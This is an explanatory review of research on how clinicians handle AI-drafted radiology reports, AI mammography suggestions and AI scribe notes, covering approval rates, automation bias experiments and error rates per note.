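Radiologists at Northwestern made 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for the typical chest X-ray and 63 for the typical X-ray of other kinds. Three-quarters of the chest drafts had at least 16 changes per 100 words, so radiologists could have signed at most about a quarter of them unchanged.

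In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, published in September 2025, Hong and colleagues directly measured how often radiologists accepted AI drafts unchanged. Five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays in seven batches, using drafts from a research model called KARA-CXR. The developers trained it on 8.8 million chest X-ray reports from South Korea and the United States, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. The drafts listed only findings, with no impression or recommendations.

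Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* says that the share of drafts radiologists approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2% between the start and the end of the study, while the average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. They approved 68.9% of the drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones. Because the radiologists had drafts from the beginning, the 25% time saving shows how much faster they became at working with drafts and doesn't measure the time saved compared with writing from scratch.

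The model was presumably the same throughout, so better drafts can't explain the rise in approvals. The radiologists may have come to trust the model for good reasons, in which case the extra approvals were harmless. After a few hundred drafts, they would have grown used to its phrasing, stopped rewriting sentences that were correct but not to their taste, and learned where it tended to go wrong.

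The other possibility is that the radiologists were checking less carefully. The fall in reading time fits this better than the rise in approvals does. The approval rate rose by only 5.6 percentage points, so even if editing a draft takes an extra 30 seconds, the rise accounts for less than 2 of the 6.5 seconds saved per X-ray. The radiologists must have become faster in other ways too, perhaps because they had got used to the software or were spending less time on the images.

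Two more radiologists rated the quality of the reports. Their scores stayed stable for normal X-rays but varied significantly for abnormal ones. This suggests that the extra approvals did little harm on normal X-rays, but their effect on abnormal ones is unclear. Hong and colleagues wrote that the radiologists' growing comfort "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports." Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that the team called for trials in real care to find out how this comfort affects decisions. A more direct test would be to count the wrong drafts that radiologists approved in the first batch and in the last. Their growing confidence would be justified if they approved more correct drafts without approving more wrong ones.

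Other researchers have asked radiologists to judge drafts alongside reports written by their colleagues:

| Evaluation | Standard | AI drafts | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| KARA-CXR reader study | Approved without changes | 54.6%, rising to 60.2% | Not tested |
| Healthcare AI Challenge, 2025 | Clinically acceptable | 65.4% | 79.6% |
| Large chest X-ray study | Accepted by readers | 70.5% | 73.3% |
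| Multicohort chest X-ray study, 2026 | Acceptable by a standard criterion | 88.4% | 89.2% |

The second row comes from *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), published by the company whose earlier model was tested, though Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology ran the evaluation independently. The third row comes from a systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, and the last row comes from ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026).

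An approval rate of 60% doesn't mean that the other 40% of drafts were dangerous, because radiologists wouldn't accept every report by a colleague either. In the large chest X-ray study, readers judged that a finding was missing from 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports. The review gives rates for invented findings of 11.3% for the AI reports and 9.7% for the radiologists' reports, but its count for the AI reports doesn't match the percentage. On this evidence, the best unedited drafts for chest X-rays come close to radiologists' own reports.

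ReachMD reports that the AI reports in the multicohort study were less likely than the radiologists' to meet the stricter standard of needing no revision, which is the standard that matters if nobody will revise them. The AI reports detected more of the abnormalities that needed follow-up but raised more false alarms. Most of the thoracic radiologists in the accompanying survey did not consider them reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports.

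Acceptance rates also depend on the radiologist. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists used software that suggested text as they wrote. Two of them accepted 68% and 66% of the suggestions, and the third accepted 41%. A department's acceptance rate may therefore rise because it has hired a radiologist who accepts suggestions more readily, even if the software has not improved.

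### Time saved on X-rays that look normal

Radiologists seem to save the most time when the AI finds nothing wrong. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, 11 radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays in late 2021, with and without detection software, an older kind of AI that scores images for abnormalities but doesn't draft reports. When the software found no abnormality, seeing its result cut the average reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. When it did find one, the time hardly changed (18.4 seconds without the result and 18.6 with it).

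A hospital in Singapore got a much larger effect by turning the detected findings into a draft. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI and then, after a four-week break, reported the same X-rays with it. The software listed each suspected finding, the radiologist accepted or rejected it, and the accepted ones went into a standard template without the use of a language model. The median time fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds for X-rays that the software classed as normal, and from 3 minutes to just under 2 for those it classed as critical.

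Twelve seconds isn't necessarily careless. Radiologists in the 2021 study averaged 13.1 seconds on X-rays where the AI had found nothing, and they were working without the AI's result. The concern is that if the software misses a tumor, it classes the X-ray as normal, and radiologists read those X-rays fastest.

In the Singapore study, radiologists removed at least one AI finding from 46.7% of the X-rays but added a finding to only 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues see the removals as a sign of active oversight, and the removals are good evidence that the radiologists checked the AI's findings. The small number of additions is harder to interpret. The software may have missed very little, or the radiologists may have stopped looking once they had reviewed its findings. The radiologists had also reported the same X-rays without AI, so comparing the two sets of reports could have helped settle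 this, but the researchers did not assess accuracy.

Radiologists can read both faster and more accurately with drafts. In an earlier study by Hong's group, drafts cut the reading time for chest X-rays from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, reports that the radiologists also became better at spotting several abnormalities. They detected 90.8% of cases with a widened mediastinum, the space between the lungs, compared with 84.3% without drafts. This would be a valuable gain because a widened mediastinum can be a sign of a torn aorta. The corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the model's developer.

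### Planted errors in chest CT drafts

A chest X-ray is one or two images, while a CT scan has hundreds, so radiologists have much more to write and can miss much more. In a small, early pilot study from Harvard, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), a qualified radiologist and two residents reported 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started half the reports from a draft and the other half from a standard template for a normal scan.

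GPT-4 produced the drafts by inserting the findings from each scan's original report into the template, so no AI looked at the scans. The researchers then had it add one to three errors, such as an invented or missing finding, to each of half the drafts. This let them control how often the drafts were wrong, but the other half were as accurate as a radiologist's report, which is more accurate than AI could be expected to produce in 2024.

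The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 with drafts (24%), but the change varied widely between readers. One reader's median fell from 678 to 356 seconds. Another's fell only from 904 to 879, and that reader's mean time rose. An independent radiologist checked the 59 usable reports for clinically significant errors and found an average of 0.27 per report begun from a draft and 0.38 per report begun from a template, a difference that was not statistically significant. Acosta and colleagues concluded that drafts may save time without making reports less accurate, even when some drafts contain errors. Four of the seven researchers, including Acosta, worked part-time for the company a2z Radiology AI, which one of them had co-founded.

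The averages amount to about eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. With so few errors, the true effect of the drafts could range from roughly 70% fewer errors to 75% more.

The study also can't show that the readers caught the planted errors, because Acosta and colleagues did not report how many remained in the final reports. About 15 of the signed reports began as flawed drafts, which contained 15 to 45 planted errors between them. The eight errors in the final reports could all have been planted errors that the readers missed, or all new errors that the readers made. The detection rate could therefore be anywhere from about half to 100%, or lower if some of the remaining planted errors were too minor to be counted.

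The overall average could also hide harm from flawed drafts. Suppose the 15 reports that began as accurate drafts had one error in total, and the 15 that began as flawed drafts had seven. The average would still be 0.27 errors per report, lower than without drafts. The researchers analyzed the two groups separately and found no significant differences, but with about 15 reports in each, they could have detected only a very large one.

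The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, so an invented nodule was easy to find and check. But if the draft omitted a real nodule, the template's sentence about normal lungs stayed in place without highlighting.

### First Read

The largest comparison of reports with and without AI drafts covers more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Aidoc, which sells AI to hospitals, announced the results on November 30, 2026, and calls the study preliminary. The product, First Read, is still investigational, although the US Food and Drug Administration has given it a designation meant to speed up its review (Aidoc, 2026).

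Independent specialist radiologists rated the reports without knowing which ones had involved First Read, according to an announcement in Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). The raters used a version of RADPEER, a scale American radiologists use to grade one another's reports.

| | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
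| CT: clinically significant discrepancy | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant discrepancy | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Aidoc presents these results as 45% fewer significant discrepancies for CT and 31% fewer for X-rays. In absolute terms, that is 20 fewer per 1,000 CT scans and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-rays, which would matter a lot in a hospital that reports hundreds of scans a day. The rates without First Read are close to the 3% to 5% that *RADAR* gives for routine reports, so the comparison group looks typical. With so many cases, chance is also unlikely to explain the difference, unless only a small share of the reports involved First Read.

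Blinding the reviewers prevents favoritism, but it doesn't make the two groups of reports comparable. If radiologists used First Read more on daytime outpatient scans than on night-time emergency scans, or if the more careful radiologists adopted it first, the First Read reports would have had fewer discrepancies even without the tool. Assigning scans at random would deal with this. The result is promising, but hospitals shouldn't rely on it until Aidoc publishes the full methods and someone outside the company repeats the study.

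Peer review of this kind is also a fairly lenient test. Aidoc's reviewers agreed with 93.9% of the X-ray reports written without First Read, whereas the readers in the large chest X-ray study accepted only 73.3% of radiologists' reports. Radiologists grading a colleague's report seem to record only clear and important discrepancies. That is reasonable for judging patient safety, but in both groups reviewers will not record subtle findings that they also overlook.

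The figures are for reports that a radiologist had read and signed, so they don't give an error rate for unedited drafts. A likely reason for the improvement is that a radiologist and an AI together miss fewer things than one reader alone. If the radiologist stops checking, that advantage disappears and the report is only as good as the draft. Aidoc acknowledges the problem of automation bias in AI-drafted reports (Hall, 2026, *Aidoc's First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*).

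The improvement is also a net figure. Two fewer discrepancies per 100 CT scans could mean that the drafts prevented two and caused none, or that they prevented five and caused three because radiologists accepted errors in them. Patients would be better off on average in both cases, but in the second, three per 100 would have a wrong report that their radiologist would have got right without the draft. To separate the two effects, researchers have to knowingly give radiologists incorrect AI output, as some have done with false prompts on mammograms.

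## Experiments in which radiologists were given wrong AI suggestions

Several research teams have deliberately shown clinicians incorrect AI output, mostly on mammograms. The output was a suggested category, a diagnosis or a mark on an image, and none of the main experiments used a drafted report. The experiments still give the clearest measurements of over-trust, because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong and could count how often clinicians followed them.

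### Wrong categories in Cologne

Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Categories 1 and 2 mean normal or benign, 3 means probably benign, and 4 and 5 mean suspicious. The category largely determines whether a woman goes home, comes back early for another scan or has a biopsy.

The best-known experiment came from University Hospital Cologne in 2023. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to categorize 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers had actually chosen every suggestion themselves, making the first ten correct and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The table combines the results with the experience figures from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

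| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average experience with mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | Almost 11 years |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

When given wrong AI suggestions, the least experienced radiologists rated between two and three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and the most experienced rated between five and six.

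All three groups of radiologists rejected roughly a fifth of the AI's correct suggestions. This shows that they were using their own judgment at least some of the time, and that it was sometimes worse than the AI's.

The experiment did not test radiologists without AI, so the drop from 80% to 20% overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right without AI, for example, correct suggestions raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Wrong categories also differ in their consequences for patients. Rating a category 2 mammogram as 1 would change little, but rating a category 4 as 2 could send a woman home with undiagnosed cancer.

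### The effect of ten correct suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten AI suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible. They worried that radiologists who had come to trust an AI might "stop critically engaging with the AI results and start mindlessly following them," according to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*.

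The radiologists had some reason to trust the AI, because its first ten suggestions were all correct. Without warning, it was then wrong in 30% of the other 40 cases. A tool with that error rate from the start would have had less than a 3% chance of getting the first ten right. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the inexperienced group rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at a median of 2. Over the whole experiment, the AI was right in 38 of 50 cases.

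All the participants began with the same run of correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much that run contributed to their over-trust. A group that saw a wrong suggestion early might have been more suspicious. But such a run is realistic. If a drafting tool makes a serious error in one of every 50 drafts, about four in five new users will see at least ten good drafts before a bad one.

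The radiologists also got faster as the experiment went on, according to a figure in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). As in Hong's study of draft chest X-ray reports, it is unclear whether they were checking less.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

The Cologne suggestions were wrong statements, but an AI can also mislead by leaving something out. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026), a British eye-tracking study, tested this with a real product. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then read the same ones with AI six weeks later. The software marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion.

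The researchers deliberately included cases the software got wrong. In 14 of the 60 cases it had failed to mark a cancer, and in another 14 it had marked something in a woman who didn't have cancer. For the unmarked cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

This is stronger evidence of harm than the Cologne result because the same people had read the same mammograms unaided. Anything they remembered from six weeks earlier should have helped them in the second round.

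False AI marks did no harm on average. Readers correctly left alone 39% of these cancer-free cases with AI, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the software made three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did so with it. They may have taken the low scores as a sign that cancer was unlikely.

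Another possible explanation for both results is that readers became more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round, and so missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Everyone read without AI first, so the order of the rounds could have contributed. The test set had only six cases in which the AI correctly marked nothing, too few to tell which explanation is right.

The changes in eye movements were much smaller than the fall in sensitivity. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. On cases with false marks, fixations lasted an average of 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led readers to overlook the cancers.

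That explanation seems incomplete, because 0.03 fewer fixations per second adds up to less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Readers may have skipped the spot where the cancer was, which an average over the whole case would hide. Or they may have looked at it and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. If so, telling clinicians to look more carefully would not help much.

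In an earlier eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI marks the right places, but it leaves less time to find cancer elsewhere. DOTmed reports that low AI scores seemed to reassure the radiologists and let them move on faster.

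### What this suggests about omissions in drafts

A cancer that the AI did not mark is the closest equivalent in these experiments to an omission in a draft. The British readers were experienced and had the evidence in front of them, but they found only a little over half as many of these cancers with AI as without it. A clinician reading a draft that leaves out a lung nodule could be reassured in the same way.

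A draft might even be more reassuring than the mammography software, because the software only left the area around a missed cancer unmarked, while a drafted X-ray report that misses a nodule usually describes the lungs as clear. A clinician reviewing a discharge summary may not see the evidence without opening the chart. But that clinician may have treated the patient and remember the nodule, which the British readers could not do.

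These differences are too large to justify applying the 32-point drop to drafts. Omissions also may not always cause more trouble than false statements, since physicians caught both about equally often in draft replies to patients.

The readers handled false marks well, as did the physicians in the children's emergency trial, who removed 82% of the unsupported additions. But drafts don't usually show a suspicion score of 10 out of 100 next to a doubtful sentence, and an invented treatment is worded as confidently as a real one.

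False AI marks can also mislead inexperienced readers of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. On scans where the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

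### Does experience protect readers?

Experience seems to help people reject a wrong suggestion that they can see. The most experienced readers did best in both the Cologne and aneurysm studies. In Cologne, inexperienced radiologists were also the most easily persuaded to choose too high a category, which can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Their average bias score was 4.0, compared with 1.2 for the very experienced group.

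Experience seems to help less when the AI misses something, since the British readers were experienced and still missed far more cancers. Research on computer-aided detection, the older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, suggests that such misses may even harm good readers more. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite an analysis in which this software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the least discriminating readers but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating. This is probably because stronger readers would have found some of the difficult cancers if the software had not reassured them, while weaker readers would have missed them anyway.

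Senior doctors may be better at spotting a strange sentence than at noticing a missing one, so a hospital can't assume that a senior doctor's signature makes an incomplete draft safe.

### Advice before or after the reader's own judgment

Having people decide before they see a suggestion might make them less easily swayed by it. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues tested this in Milan with six breast radiologists, who each read 200 mammograms three times between March and June 2024. They read first without AI, then with AI recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heatmaps, which color the parts of an image that most influenced the AI.

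The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category. In half of the altered cases, the radiologist saw the recommendation before making a decision. In the other half, the radiologist decided first and could then revise. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* gives the number of times the altered recommendation misled them:

| | AI advice first | Radiologist's own reading first |
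|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| Recommendation and heatmap | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Deciding first made almost no difference, which is disappointing for anyone relying on this safeguard. However, with 180 readings of each kind, the study could have missed a benefit of around ten percentage points.

The two columns also measure slightly different things. When the AI's advice came first, the count includes some mistakes that radiologists would have made alone. When they read the case first, it includes only correct answers that they then gave up. Their unaided accuracy was 86.2% on the cases with unaltered recommendations. If it was similar on the altered ones, they started with about 155 correct answers out of 180 and gave up 39% of them.

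Each altered recommendation was only one category away from the original, so radiologists may often have seen accepting it as a reasonable compromise. A radiologist who had chosen category 2 might have rejected a suggested 5 but accepted a 3.

Pesapane's later opinion article, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, still recommends reading the image before opening the AI's output, and calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on the AI's answer. The Milan results give that advice little support, but a department that records the first reading can at least count how often radiologists change a correct answer to a wrong one.

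For a discharge summary, deciding first would mean writing the summary before seeing the draft, so there would be no point in having the AI draft it. A clinician could instead spend a minute listing the diagnosis, the medication changes and the outstanding tests, and then check that the draft covers them. This might work better for omissions than deciding first did for categories, because the clinician would have specific items to look for. The Milan experiment did not test anything like this.

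### Heatmaps and other explanations

Heatmaps roughly halved how often the altered recommendations misled the Milan radiologists. The two least experienced improved most. When they saw the advice first, the share of cases in which they were misled fell from 41.7% to 20.0% with heatmaps. For the two most experienced, the share fell from 30.0% to about one in six.

The heatmaps may not account for all of the improvement, for two reasons. The heatmap session always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time and had more practice with the AI. The altered recommendations may also have conflicted with their heatmaps. The researchers changed the category after the AI had analyzed the image, so the heatmap presumably still showed what had led the AI to its original answer. When an AI makes a real mistake, the recommendation and the heatmap come from the same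 faulty analysis and are more likely to agree.

A much larger randomized experiment, published in *JAMA* in December 2023, tested AI explanations using a model that really was faulty. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave hospital clinicians short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part and that half saw a heatmap with each AI rating.

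Some of the models were reasonably accurate. The researchers had trained others to be biased, for example by rating pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives these results with AI:

| | AI rating only | AI rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
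| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, and this improvement was not statistically significant. Some heatmaps clearly showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density when diagnosing pneumonia. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that an AI could be biased by a patient's demographics, so many may not have understood what the heatmaps showed.

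The *JAMA* trial deserves more weight than the Milan study because it randomized who saw heatmaps and had 457 participants instead of six. But most of its clinicians were not imaging specialists, and breast radiologists may be better at noticing when a heatmap makes no sense. According to Pesapane's article, a heatmap shows which parts of an image the AI relied on but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing.

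The nearest equivalent in a draft is a link from each fact to the note it came from, as in New York University's tool. The clinician still has to open the link, and the *JAMA* trial suggests that people can accept a mistake even when evidence of it is on the screen.

### How far this applies to drafted text

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than imaging software normally is. It gave wrong suggestions in 30% of the later Cologne cases and the Milan cases, and made errors in almost half of the British ones. The results are therefore evidence about what happens when an AI is wrong, but they don't show whether using it does more harm than good.

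Suppose 1,000 women have breast cancer and the AI fails to mark 100 of the cancers. At the rates in the British study, readers would find 39 of those 100 with AI and 71 without it, a loss of 32. To make up for this, the AI would have to help them find 32 more of the other 900 cancers, an improvement of less than four percentage points.

Patients can benefit from AI support even if radiologists sometimes trust it too much, provided that the AI is usually right. MASAI, a large Swedish trial reviewed by Sánchez, suggests that this happens in practice. It randomized almost 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), so AI support does not seem to have led radiologists to miss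 more cancers.

Drafts of discharge summaries are less reliable than screening software. Stanford physicians noticed omissions in a quarter of the drafts they commented on, so an error rate of 30% is plausible for a long document. However, most errors in a summary matter less than a missed cancer.

The setting was also artificial, as in Biro's simulation. The participants knew they were in a study and that their mistakes would not hurt anyone. The AI's frequent errors may also have kept them alert. The British readers had little experience with AI, while a clinician who has signed hundreds of good drafts may be more trusting. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

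Wrong advice from a person can mislead doctors as much as wrong advice from an AI, or more. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision when a wrong first opinion came from an AI rather than a human. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Senior doctors who sign reports drafted by trainees may therefore also be misled by some of the trainees' errors.

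Of these experiments, another trial in Sánchez's review is the closest to drafted text. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult a language model's suggestions while working through six invented cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course did not prevent this effect, though it may have reduced it; the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

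## Consultation notes and referral letters written by AI scribes

A clinician reviewing an AI scribe's draft took part in the conversation it describes, an advantage the readers in those experiments did not have. But the conversation is over by the time the draft appears, while a mammogram stays on the screen for the reader to check. A clinician who sees 20 patients before turning to the notes has to remember 20 conversations without mixing them up.

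### From speech to a signed note

An AI scribe can introduce errors when speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, or when a language model turns the transcript into a note or letter.

Transcription is now fairly accurate on average. Professional human transcribers get about 6% of words wrong, according to *For the record*, and the best commercial system in a test on dictated orthodontic records got 5.4% wrong. At that rate, the transcript of a 2,000-word consultation would still have more than 100 wrong words, and the average doesn't show which ones. One system in the test changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Speech recognition also often omits or mistranscribes short answers such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh," which may be a patient's only reply to a question about chest pain. Error rates are higher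 in noisy rooms, for non-native English speakers, and for Black patients than for white patients.

The language model can introduce errors even when the transcript is perfect. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, none of them with real patients. In one consultation, the clinician proposes a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and then says "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm." The transcript contains both the proposal and the withdrawal, so the model has to recognize that the second cancels the first. Two of the three products got this wrong, and one note included "Thumb spica applied."

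The splint error counts as an inaccuracy by the definitions used here, though Fox and colleagues could not fit it into the published classifications. The clinician did mention a splint, so the error was not a pure invention, and it was not a mishearing either. The next clinician to read the note could conclude that the patient had a thumb injury. Some of the notes gave a different plan further down, so a careful reader might have caught the mistake without remembering the visit.

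Other errors from the same study have a similar pattern, in which the note turns something tentative, missing or unheard into a definite statement:

| In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|
| A heart tracing still to be arranged | A heart tracing performed that day |
| A choice between two antibiotics | Prescriptions for both |
| Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day |
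| An inaudible answer about allergies, from a patient with chest pain | An aspirin allergy |
| A telephone call about a rash | A physical examination describing the rash |

The aspirin error is probably the most dangerous of these, because doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack and could withhold it from this patient. A clinician might well remember that the consultation was by telephone, but is less likely to remember whether the patient answered a routine question about allergies.

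Human review can work well on transcription errors. *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a detection rate of about 88%. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors in notes written by AI scribes, because a misheard word often leaves a speech recognition sentence that makes no sense, which the reader notices, whereas a language model will usually write a sensible sentence around the word.

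### How a low rate per sentence becomes a high rate per note

The most widely quoted error rates for scribe notes come from employees of Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested 18 versions of their instructions and workflow on 25 transcripts each of mock primary care consultations, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They labelled 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) as hallucinations and 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as omissions.

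Only 82 of the 191 hallucinations were fabrications. Another 56 reversed a positive or negative statement, and the rest got the context or cause of something wrong. The "1.5% hallucination rate" is therefore better read as the share of sentences that were false for any reason.

A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a note has about 29 sentences. If each sentence has the same independent chance of being false, the share of notes with at least one false sentence is:

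1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 = 35%

Asgari and colleagues also marked errors as major if they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. The same calculation for each type of error gives:

| Error | Number in 450 notes | Average per note | Estimated share of notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence | 191 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Major false sentence | 84 | 0.19 | 17% |
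| Omission | 1,712 | 3.8 | 98% |
| Major omission | 286 | 0.64 | 47% |

By this estimate, more than half of the notes had a major error of one kind or the other. A family doctor with 25 consultations in a day would sign about 720 sentences. Of these, 11 would be false, including five with errors that could affect treatment.

These shares are probably too high, because errors are concentrated in bad notes. One of the 18 versions, which had the model list facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 false sentences. Excluding that version lowers the estimated share of notes with a false sentence from 35% to about 28%.

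The number of errors also depended heavily on the instructions. With one version, 25 notes contained four major false sentences and 24 major omissions. The team then rewrote the instructions to set a fixed layout and require "unknown" where information was missing. With the new instructions, notes from 25 transcripts contained one major false sentence and ten major omissions, which still left 11 major errors for the clinician to find.

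Asgari and colleagues report that their best versions made fewer major errors than earlier research found in human-written notes. The studies may have counted errors differently, and the company has an interest in the result. Still, the counts are more useful than most because two people read every sentence and the team published its bad versions along with the good ones.

### One note in three

Fox and colleagues used software to look for errors, which let them search far more thoroughly than would be practical for a human team. The three scribes produced 565 notes, because one product wrote two versions of the note for most consultations. A language model searched every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 as important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then checked each of these against the transcript, under instructions to reject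 it if they had any defensible reason to. A third model settled disagreements.

Only 618 of the proposed errors were kept, or roughly 265 after allowing for repeats. They were in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rate for individual products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%, but these rates don't give a fair ranking because the product with the lowest rate received typed transcripts while the others received audio.

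Two clinicians separately checked samples of the results. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. They also judged that all 13 errors they saw that the software had rejected were real. The software had evidently rejected many genuine errors because someone could defend them.

The headline rate therefore depends heavily on how strict the check is about what counts as an error. The strict procedure found errors in 27.8% of a sample of 115 notes. When Fox and colleagues told one of the same models to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before sign-off, it found errors in 96.5% of them. "One note in three" is best understood as the share of notes with an error so clear that a determined attempt to dismiss it failed.

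The test conditions also caused some errors that would be less common in a clinic. The scribes had no access to patient records, so they sometimes invented names, sexes and dates. One named a patient "Gemzar," a brand of chemotherapy. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

Omissions made up only 23.1% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in the human audits. This doesn't show that these scribes omitted less, because the checking models upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. The rates differ because a fabrication is easy to confirm against a transcript, while confirming an omission requires judging what the note should have included.

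Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% found in real care at UC Davis Health in California. *The Third Listener* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes the California study, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. In 19 of the rated notes (5.3%), the physicians reported an error that could pose a serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected it. At that rate, a physician who sees 20 patients a day would get about one such note daily. As in the Stanford discharge summary trial, the count excludes any errors the physicians missed.

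SmarterArticles also describes how Ontario's Auditor General used simulated recordings to test 20 scribes that the province had approved for doctors. Nine fabricated information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed important details about patients' mental health. Each figure counts the scribes that made a mistake at least once, so the figures show that the problems are widespread but not how often they occur.

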